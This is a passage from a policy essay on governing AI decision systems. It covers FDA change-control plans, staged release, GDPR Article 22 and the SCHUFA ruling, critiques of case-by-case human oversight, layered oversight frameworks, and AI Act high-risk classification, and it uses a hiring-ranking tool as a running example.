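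The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original model catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new model catches more than 87%. If the new model catches 900 of 1,000 test emergencies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 88% to 92%. The whole interval is above 87%, so the model passes. If it catches 90 of 100, its score is the same, but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. The model fails because the test was too small to rule out a decline of three points or more.

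The manufacturer must also show a significant fall in false alarms. If it does, it can update the labelling, tell users about the change, record it and release the new version without another application.

In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict that a patient will become unstable. This could be an improvement, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs to apply again before it can sell the device for that purpose. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer also has to apply again if it makes a planned change but must judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan.

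In its guidance, the FDA also recommends that manufacturers explain how they will track harmful events for each version after an update, how they will notice if the device gets worse for some groups of patients, and whether they have criteria for returning to the previous version. Because these are recommendations, the quality of the monitoring depends a good deal on what the FDA accepts in each application.

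A similar plan for the hiring tool might allow retraining as long as the top 60 contains no fewer suitable candidates than before, both overall and among people with career breaks. The AI Act's exemption for changes planned at the first conformity assessment works similarly, but the provider of a hiring tool carries out that assessment itself, so nobody outside the company would have to agree that its limits were strict enough. A plan also governs only the changes that the provider makes, so someone still has to watch for changes in the applicants.

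### The cost to the first people affected

The main objection to monitoring is that somebody has to be harmed before anyone finds the fault. Even live oversight can come too late. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for the police to arrest and search. Officers may release an innocent person after checking the case, but by then the system has done some harm. The people who suffer these first errors usually have not agreed to take part in a test, and the provider benefits from what it learns.

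Advocates can reply that tests before release will always miss something, so the practical aim is to limit how many people are harmed. That number depends on how many people the system affects each month, how often it makes the error and how long it takes someone to stop it. Suppose 50 employers each use the hiring tool on 2,000 applications a month, and it misreads the diplomas of 1% of applicants. That is 1,000 people a month, or 3,000 if it takes three months to find the fault. If the provider had started with two employers, the fault would have affected 120 people in the same three months.

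For this reason, the provider could release the tool in stages. At first, the tool could score applications without showing recruiters the results, so that nobody is turned down because of it. The provider would then compare its ranking with the recruiters' choices. Next, two employers could use the scores while their recruiters also read a large random sample of low-ranked applications. The provider would sell the tool more widely only if these stages went well.

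The provider also needs to decide in advance which results would make it suspend the tool. For example, it might do so if recruiters find more than two suitable candidates in a random sample of 100 low-ranked applications. If it waits until it has the results to decide, it will also have customers and sales targets, and may be tempted to explain away a bad figure. But if the threshold is very strict, the provider will sometimes suspend a good tool because of an unlucky sample.

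Rare errors are hard to find in small stages. If a system makes no serious errors in 300 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Starting small can also delay the discovery of subtle faults, such as the career-break penalty, which became clear only after ten posts. A provider therefore has to expand the tool's use at some point without knowing that it is safe, and keep checking it for faults.

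The law contains only parts of this approach. Under Article 76 of the AI Act, as published by Osborne Clarke, authorities can suspend, end or require changes to a test in real-world conditions after a serious incident. The FDA asks manufacturers whether an update will go to every device or only to particular places, such as one hospital. But neither Article 26 nor Article 72 of the Act requires a company to release a system in stages or set a stopping threshold in advance, so for now the first people to encounter a new hiring tool depend largely on the provider's caution.

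Staged release makes the most sense when people can undo the harm. The manufacturer of an insulin pump needs much stronger evidence before release, however small the first stage is, because a faulty pump can cause permanent harm.

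## The case for a human decision in each serious case, and what it does for autonomy

Even a certified and closely monitored hiring tool can reject an accountant whose application nobody has read. Certification and monitoring can make such mistakes rarer, but advocates of a human decision in each serious case object that an organisation can still deny somebody a job, a loan or a benefit without anyone there having considered the person.

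Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings, and permanently shut out those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while their accounts were off. After 171 French drivers complained, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have reviewed these decisions first, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine.

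Software often lacks a fact that would change the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on how to organise human review, describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A human assessor might quickly notice that the employee had a dentist appointment that day.

Responsibility is another reason to have a person decide. If a recruiter rejects the accountant, she or a court can ask that recruiter why. If no one looked at her application, the employer is still legally responsible, but nobody there weighed it against what the rejection would mean for her. She may reasonably feel wronged by this even if the tool ranked her correctly.

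*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the requirement for a human decision to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took it over in 2018.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without any human intervention. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, Article 22 already applies to hiring tools.

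An organisation may still fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Fully automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

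An employer with 2,000 applications might rely on the contract exception, but it is debatable whether automation is necessary, since recruiters could read more files if the employer gave them more time. Consent is also doubtful, because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) explains that Article 22 of the GDPR contains two kinds of protection: human review before the decision as the general rule, and human review afterwards, on request, where an exception applies.

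### When a score is already a decision

An employer could try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter confirm whatever the tool proposes. The leading case on scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

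The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The CJEU also ruled that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

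In hiring, the ruling matters most for the 1,940 applicants below the top 60. If recruiters almost never read past number 60, a rank of 1,400 leads to rejection about as reliably as a low credit score does. A court could then treat the ranking as the decision, even if a recruiter clicks "confirm" before the emails go out. The comparison is imperfect because SCHUFA passed its scores to a separate company, while an employer may run the hiring tool itself. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) also notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. An applicant would need similar evidence about recruiters, most of which is probably in the employer's logs.

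The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Rijo reports that in February 2025 the CJEU ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they claim trade secrecy, an authority or a court has to examine that. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

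### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require this involvement to be meaningful, not just a token gesture. Levitina explains that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider other information besides the system's output. Ben Green doubts that individual reviewers can generally do this, even if the rules require it.

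The Dutch Data Protection Authority acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "meaningful". Its draft gives organisations questions instead of a checklist, such as whether assessors have, or can get, more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data. The draft also covers workload, timing, training and screen design.

Two of its examples show how formal authority can mean little in practice. In one, an algorithm gives a job applicant a 9 for leadership based on the cover letter. An assessor who forms a poor impression of the applicant in the interview may start to doubt that impression, because a feeling is harder to defend than a number. In the other, assessors at an intermediary that handles insurance claims can change the result, but their employer has told them not to decide for policyholders too often.

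Workload is the easiest part to measure. At four seconds a file, one recruiter could confirm all 1,990 rejections in a little over two hours. At five minutes a file, she would need about 166 hours, or more than four working weeks. A two-hour review of that many files is plainly a token one, but regulators have not said how much more time would be enough.

Adding a human reviewer can leave the applicant worse off. Levitina warns that an organisation may treat a decision as outside Article 22 because somebody reviewed it, and then not tell the applicant about the automation. The applicant will find it very hard to discover that the review was a formality, and so has little chance to complain. Levitina proposes always telling people about automated processing and how much the human reviewer contributed. The AI Act's right to know about AI in hiring should fill part of this gap once the Act's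 duties for hiring tools apply.

### Changes in the United Kingdom and the EU

The United Kingdom has moved from a prohibition towards a right of appeal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, according to Rijo. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data. A British employer can therefore let the tool reject the accountant without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent, but it must let her contest the result and obtain human intervention.

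The EU is considering a smaller change, in a second bill that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. This bill is also called the Digital Omnibus but is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. It would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so an employer would no longer face the objection that its recruiters could read more files.

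EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, object that the proposal moves away from a general ban on automated decisions. The Commission's wording replaces a right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. But it still permits them "only" in those cases, so the wider contract exception seems the more important change.

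In May, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, discussed a draft that restored the "right not to be subject" wording. The draft's preamble appears to keep the Commission's point that a decision can be automated even if a person could make it. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final text can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 stays as it is until the institutions adopt the bill.

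The same bill could make automated decisions harder to discover. Most people find out about them by asking an organisation for their data, a method that Uber drivers have used to defend their rights. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that the bill would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU, according to a study from the European Trade Union Institute.

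### Whose autonomy oversight protects

The White Paper did not specify whose autonomy human oversight should protect. Hiring involves the autonomy of at least three groups: applicants whom employers judge, recruiters who use the tool, and job-seekers whose own choices an AI system may steer.

For the applicant, autonomy means having some say in what happens to her. Certification gives her no direct say, although it can require the provider to build in explanations that the employer can pass on. Monitoring may remove the career-break penalty for next year's applicants without anyone contacting her. If a recruiter reviews her file before the rejection, she has a better chance of a fair result, but she still takes no part, and the recruiter may make the same mistake about the foreign diploma as the tool. She can start an appeal herself and use it to add what the file lacks, such as a certificate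 showing that the diploma is equivalent to a local one.

How well appeals work depends on what the employer tells rejected applicants. Suppose 5% of the 1,990 rejected applicants appeal, regardless of why the tool ranked them low. Recruiters then have about 100 files to read, but on average only one of the 20 applicants with misread diplomas will be among them. If the rejection email says that the tool found no accounting qualification, those 20 people will see the mistake. If half of them appeal, recruiters can correct ten cases. The career-break penalty is harder to recognise, because applicants may be told only that they were a weak overall match. Appeals also favour confident people with time to spare. An employer could leave time for appeals by sending provisional rejections and waiting a week before inviting anyone to interview.

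The recruiter's autonomy is her freedom to use her own judgment. Certification can help by requiring a screen that lets her easily override the ranking, and perhaps shows her the application before the score. If a manager monitors how often each recruiter departs from the ranking, she may stop doing so, but if the records show that her departures led to good hires, she has grounds to continue. Compulsory review of every file guarantees her a role, but with two hours for 1,990 files, it mostly makes her answerable for decisions she had no time to consider. A right of appeal reduces her freedom, because somebody else can overturn her decision, but the loss is reasonable. Her freedom to judge also lets her act on prejudice, so protecting her autonomy does not guarantee the applicant's.

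A job-seeker may also use AI herself, such as a chatbot that suggests which jobs to apply for. If it keeps suggesting junior jobs, she may never try for a senior one, and no employer will have rejected her. Article 22 helps little here because it is hard to identify a decision about her. Case-by-case review would require somebody to read her private conversations, which is itself an intrusion. She can't easily appeal either, since she doesn't know what a better chatbot would have advised.

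Certification and monitoring help this user more. Before release, the provider can submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name and compare the suggestions. Afterwards, it can look for the same difference across thousands of conversations. She also needs some control of her own, such as knowing whether employers pay for recommendations and being able to change the settings. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but advice that is a little too cautious would rarely fall under that ban.

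### Individual justice and the objection to human decisions

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, the Oxford researcher Reuben Binns gives a deeper reason for human judgment, which is individual justice. He takes this to require that an organisation assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Credit scoring, as the SCHUFA judgment describes it, works in almost the opposite way. The agency assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the others did. More data can make the group smaller, but the agency still judges her as a member of it.

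A person can notice a circumstance that nobody thought to include and decide that it matters. The accountant may have kept a local charity's books during a career break to care for a parent. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, citing Binns, describes a division of labour in which algorithms reflect general patterns and people attend to the circumstances of the case.

Recruiters generalise too, and may hold career breaks against people more than the tool does. Defenders of individual justice can reply that a recruiter can at least set the generalisation aside when she reads the explanation. But software may now be able to do the same, since language models can read a cover letter and an employer can instruct one to look for unusual circumstances. The argument for a human decision then has to rest more on who should decide what counts, and answer for that decision, than on who can understand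 the letter.

Individual justice can also conflict with equal treatment. Two accountants with the same record may get different results because one had a more sympathetic recruiter. A tool that applies the same rule to both is consistent, though it may make the same mistake in both cases.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by public bodies. Huq considers several justifications, including accuracy, individual treatment, and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and finds that none supports a general right. Huq would usually prefer an enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Roughly, a tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the applicants it rates as 70% likely to be suitable really are suitable.

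Suppose 1,000 honest drivers are suspected of fraud in a year, and software would wrongly suspend 50 of them while human investigators would wrongly suspend 80. If investigators had to make the decision, 30 more drivers would lose their income, and knowing that a person had considered their case would probably not comfort them much.

Human decisions are not necessarily easier to challenge than automated ones. The Dutch draft concedes that people do not always decide better or more transparently than algorithms, and that they can sometimes point only to a feeling. A recruiter may also sincerely give a reason that was not the real one. Researchers can run a tool thousands of times with one detail changed, which they cannot do with a recruiter.

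Supporters of human decisions can reply that in hiring, nobody can fully check whether the tool is well calibrated, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A single tool is also more likely to repeat its mistakes. If 50 employers use the same software, they may all reject an applicant because it misjudges her foreign diploma, which some of 50 human recruiters would probably understand. This is a strong argument against relying on one unchecked tool, but employers could also address the problem by using different tools or having outsiders test them.

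The fraud example also compares investigators with software, although many organisations would use both. An investigator who can correct the software may do better than either would alone, or may override good results and do worse than the software alone. Only experiments on reviewers can show which happens more often.

### A human decision or an appeal

The arguments support having a person decide before action is taken when an appeal would come too late or the affected person is unable to make one. An appeal cannot undo a night in custody after a wrongful arrest. A family that loses its benefits may be unable to pay the rent while it waits for its appeal to be decided. Canada's federal government applies a similar idea by requiring a person to make the final decision when it uses higher-impact systems.

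Hiring is less clear-cut. Recruiters would need weeks to decide all 1,990 cases properly, and deciding them in two hours would add almost nothing. The accountant would gain more from a specific explanation and a quick appeal to someone with the authority to reinstate her application, preferably not the recruiter who confirmed the rejection. An explanation alone is not enough, because if she learns that the tool misread her diploma but nobody will correct it, she understands her situation better but still has no say in it.

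This is closer to the UK's new rule than to Article 22. Unlike the EU's prohibition, it does nothing for people who do not appeal, so recruiters would still need to read a random sample of those people's applications before the employer fills the post.

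## The case for institutional approval instead of individual overseers

Appeals and reviews of individual files depend on a recruiter who can tell when the tool is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that lawmakers have assumed, without checking, that people have this ability.

Green uses "human oversight" more narrowly than the AI Act does, to mean a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The term covers a judge who decides whether to follow a risk score, but not a city council that bans the score. Green's criticism therefore applies to case-by-case review. Green wants institutions to decide first whether an agency should use the system at all.

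### What the 41 policies require

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for families reported to child welfare services.

Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that human approval may be only a token step, and that the rule changes nothing in courts and child welfare, where algorithms have caused the most controversy, because a person usually makes the final decision there already.

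Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion. For example, Northpointe, which developed COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool can make mistakes and encouraged staff to override it where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines this precisely, but Green finds that it generally requires overseers to have authority, exercise independent judgment, and understand how the system works.

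### The two flaws

Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Green bases this on experiments and field studies in which people often accepted bad advice and overrode good advice. Such failures are to be expected, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This reasoning is weaker where the overseer has information that the system lacks, such as what a foreign diploma is worth.

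The second objection is that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using an algorithm that they trust only if staff frequently overrule it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consider a score that may not change any. The court could answer that a score can be one factor among several without being decisive. But judges would then need to know how much weight to give it, and Green doubts they can.

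Human oversight also gives senior people someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because a face recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, since they chose to put such a system into use.

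Something similar could happen in hiring if a court found that the ranking tool discriminated against people with career breaks. The employer could point out that a recruiter confirmed every rejection and had full authority to change it. The head of personnel, who bought the tool and allowed four seconds for each file, might never have to explain either choice. Green would judge the recruiter by whether anyone could reasonably have done the job she was given, without excusing her completely.

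Green would still object to some uses of AI with better overseers. Green considers face recognition by the police, for example, unjust even when the system is accurate, and thinks competent overseers would only make such uses harder to oppose. This part of the argument depends on a judgment about policing, since someone who accepts accurate face recognition by the police has no reason to object to better oversight of it.

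### Justification first, then public approval

Green's alternative requires two stages before an agency may use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency first writes a report that justifies the algorithm and any human oversight it proposes. The public or an elected body then reviews the report and decides whether to approve it.

The report has to show that the use does not cross a "red line", meaning a use that should be banned outright. It then considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The standard rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations as follows:

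| | Decision needs little individual judgment | Decision needs much individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes all or most of the decision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows a benefit |

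Checking whether applicants for a nursing post hold a valid licence needs little judgment, so a well-tested tool could do it almost alone. Choosing among 2,000 accountants needs much more judgment, and the lack of evidence on rejected applicants makes it hard to show that a tool's ranking is trustworthy. Under Green's scheme, recruiters should probably make that choice without the tool until there is better evidence.

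If people will work with the algorithm, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public to find where the collaboration fails, then testing the most promising design on practitioners. An agency would adopt the hiring tool only if it improved recruiters' decisions and recruiters could catch its errors. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring the recruiters afterwards. Green would presume that oversight does not work until the agency shows that it does. The AI Act's self-assessment procedure does not expressly require such proof.

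For the public stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. The departments must publish reports on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting. American federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final rule responds to them.

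### Oversight designed around distrust

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, agrees with Green that the problem is one of institutional design, but would use that design mainly to make overseers more reliable. Laux starts from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can remove politicians and courts can overrule officials because anyone in power may be incompetent or self-interested. Overseers of AI may likewise lack the skill to spot an error or have a reason to ignore it.

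Laux proposes six principles. Organisations should justify their oversight, preferably with tests of how people behave, and be open about how it works. Outside auditors should rotate, groups should make some of the decisions, and no single oversight body should become too powerful. People harmed by bad oversight should be able to appeal or go to court.

These principles can conflict. An audit firm that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the provider of the hiring tool, but if the firm changed every year, each new one would have to learn how the tool works. Group decisions also have limits. If three recruiters each judge an application correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If all three see the same misleading score first, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the gain will shrink.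 Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for this benefit, because they have no majority when they disagree. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification may therefore do more to guard against a careless or dishonest operator than to improve judgment.

Laux also sees a difficulty in Green's demand for evidence. Most people agree that fewer deaths and injuries are better, so researchers can test whether overseers prevent them. But a test of fairness depends on the chosen definition of fairness, and a long report full of results may hide that choice.

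### Three layers of overseers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Laux, give the main reply to Green in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They accept that oversight can become symbolic and that individual overseers can become scapegoats. They would keep the individual overseer but surround her with other people who have different information and powers. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person at the screen does not count as success.

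The framework has at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can change the system or the way people work with it. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. People in each layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and pass on problems they can't solve.

One example is a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans. The system marks suspicious areas, estimates the probability of a bleed and can move urgent scans up the list. A radiologist provides the real-time layer of oversight by comparing the system's output with the images and the patient's history. If the system has missed a bleed, she overrides it, corrects the report and alerts the doctors treating the patient.

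A radiologist who corrects the system may not know that her colleagues have corrected the same sort of error. Suppose that in one month radiologists correct the system on 12 of 150 scans taken after brain surgery (8%) and on 20 of 2,000 other scans (1%). A clinical safety officer who compares these figures would see that the system does worse on surgery patients. The hospital's radiology governance committee could then stop using the system for them, while the clinical lead tells the vendor. In the compliance layer, a compliance officer or regulator would check whether the system still meets the conditions of its approval. The regulator could require the vendor to retrain it, or withdraw the approval.

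Much of this information comes from the radiologists, which is its weak point. If the system misses a bleed and a tired radiologist misses it too, nobody records a correction. Suppose the system was wrong on 24 of the 150 scans and radiologists caught only half of those errors. The safety officer would see an error rate of 8% instead of 16%, and if radiologists became less careful, the figure would fall and the system would appear to improve. The hospital therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the radiologist who first read the scan. A senior radiologist could reread 50 of the 138 uncorrected scans without seeing the AI's result. That sample would contain about four of the missed errors on average. Gaube and colleagues include audits by senior radiologists in their example but do not specify that they should be blind.

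Another example of the framework's use is a hiring system that scores recorded video interviews. Poor sound and unfamiliar accents can cause transcription errors, which lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager gets a warning when the transcript looks unreliable and can then make her own assessment of the applicant. A technician compares scores across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether any differences are unfair. Either can stop the system. Writing down this arrangement showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

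Gaube and colleagues tried their template in four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. Experts could use it to describe oversight, and doing so could reveal gaps, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduced harm. The framework therefore offers a plausible way to make an organisation less dependent on any one overseer, but does not refute Green's claim that people make poor overseers.

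*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes a more direct test for what it calls "fictional human oversight", meaning arrangements that only look like human control. It recommends checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently, and whether their organisation protects them when they do. An arrangement would fail this test if a recruiter could override the ranking but got a poor appraisal for slowing down recruitment. The paper also recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

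Green and Gaube's group partly agree, since Green also wants monitoring after release and the group's layered framework lets committees suspend a system. The main difference is that Green would keep a system out of use while the evidence is missing, whereas the layered framework does not require this.

### Who would judge the evidence

Cambridge has since shown both the value and the limits of the model Green recommends. The council approved automatic licence-plate readers by six votes to three in February 2025. In September, worried about federal surveillance, councillors asked for a reassessment before the readers went into use. By October the readers were already running, and the council unanimously asked for them to be turned off, according to Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025). The city removed 16 of them. City of Cambridge's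 *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) explains that a month later the supplier's technicians installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge, because nobody had cancelled an old work order. The city ended the contract. Advance approval had not prevented these problems, but the council could change its mind and the city had the power to act on its new decision.

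In May 2026 the council considered ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors that alerts police to possible gunshots. By the police department's count, 65% of its alerts in Cambridge had been false. The city manager replied that it did not always have to be accurate to help officers respond faster. The acting police commissioner cited two shootings in its favour, but one was outside the sensors' range and a patrol had also heard the other. Cambridge Day's *Council drops ShotSpotter in close vote* (2026) reports that five councillors voted to remove it, two voted against and two "present". Councillor Marc McGovern did not think the city would be less safe without it, but was swayed by the city's lack of control over who could access the data under the current federal administration.

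An experiment on police officers would not have raised that concern, which is a good reason to let elected representatives consider it. But the debate did not settle how many useful early responses the city got in return for the false alarms. Councillors can decide whether a benefit is worth a loss of privacy, but they are less well placed to judge whether a study measured the benefit correctly. Independent researchers could assess the evidence and publish their view before the council votes. Green does not specify who should do this, and acknowledges that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

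A model law in ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* would let a council approve a technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that no less harmful alternative would be as effective, that the rules for using the technology protect civil rights, and that no group will be disproportionately affected. A council could reach all these conclusions without seeing a test of whether officers recognise a false alert, which Green's first stage would require.

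Reviewers also need time and access. San Francisco passed a similar law in 2019, but six years later, 31 technologies that were already in use when it passed still had no approved plan for their use, according to the Controller's Office's *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025). The auditors criticised the law for treating all technologies alike, however little they affect privacy. Green would require approval only above some threshold of risk, which should reduce the backlog. Secrecy may be harder to overcome. According to an analysis in Lawfare, local surveillance laws are promising, but vendors use nondisclosure agreements to shield their products from scrutiny. An agency that followed Green's proposal would have to reject such vendors.

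### Private employers

Green proposes this for governments but notes that much of the criticism also applies to companies. A city that used the ranking tool to hire its own accountants could follow both stages. A private employer could complete the first stage by writing down why it needs the tool and what evidence shows that recruiters can correct it. The provider could run the experiment once and publish the results so that 50 employers don't have to repeat it.

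Each employer would still have to show that its own recruiters have enough time and authority, because an experiment that gives recruiters five minutes per file is little evidence of how they would perform in an office that allows four seconds. The AI Act should address this more fully. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

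The second stage is harder to transfer because a private company has no electorate. Its managers answer to the owners, and a works council, where one exists, represents current employees, so neither represents rejected applicants. A public regulator could publish the employer's justification, invite comments and decide whether to approve the tool, but if it had to do this for every employer, its queue could soon be longer than San Francisco's.

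Companies could object that they need less democratic control than governments do, since an applicant who dislikes one employer's methods can apply to another, while a defendant cannot choose a different court. This distinction is reasonable when employers hire in different ways, but much less convincing if most of them buy the same ranking tool and so repeat its mistakes.

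## Does intended use settle how much oversight a system needs?

A regulator that cannot examine every employer's software needs a rule for choosing which systems to examine. Under the AI Act, the choice depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, as described by its provider. That description largely determines whether the strictest duties apply, including the duty to make human oversight possible.

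The provider has to define a system's intended use before releasing it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't describe its tool as a filing assistant in the manual while advertising it as the fastest way to find the ten best applicants.

The European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of the year as the date for final adoption. No final version seems to have appeared by late November. The Commission plans to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states, before adoption, but the European Commission's summary of the board's 18 November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), does not mention a final version. Neither does the list of recent developments in *The EU AI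 Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), compiled a few days later. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow them.

### Which purposes count as high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. One is for products already covered by their own safety laws. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An insulin pump would normally qualify.

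The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses named within each area count. In employment, these include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance. The list is exhaustive, so a harmful use that nobody thought of stays outside it until the Commission adds it. The Commission must review the list every year.

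Small differences in intended use can decide whether a system is high-risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system is exempt if it writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because an unnecessary requirement can exclude people before anyone reads their applications.

Who uses a system also matters. A system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk when an employment agency runs it, but not when a jobseeker uses it herself and nobody else sees the results. The Commission reasons that the jobseeker starts and controls the process, outside any employer's recruitment. This is sensible where she can ignore a bad suggestion, but it doesn't account for a chatbot that keeps steering a woman towards junior jobs, even though an agency's system may have the same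 fault.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse does not normally make a system high-risk, because such misuse falls outside the intended purpose. The provider of the ranking tool has to plan for misuse only because the tool is already high-risk. The provider of a spreadsheet assistant for accounts departments has no such duty, even if the provider knows that a few customers use the assistant to score applicants.

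### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the list can still avoid high-risk status if it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) gives four grounds for this, and meeting any one is enough. The table applies them to hiring. Most of the examples are the Commission's, but those in the second row apply its reasoning to a case it does not discuss.

| Ground for exemption | Exempt | Still high-risk |
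|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register | Gives each applicant a risk score after a background check |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Flags contradictions in a recruiter's written assessment | Proposes a substantially different shortlist |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | Evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics to explain unusual decisions |
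| Preparing for an assessment | Puts CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Scores each CV against the job description |

None of these grounds applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their ability to do a job. The ranking tool does this, so its provider can never use the exceptions. If the personnel department bought an AI system to monitor its recruiters and find those who rarely depart from the ranking, that system would also be high-risk, because it would profile the department's own staff.

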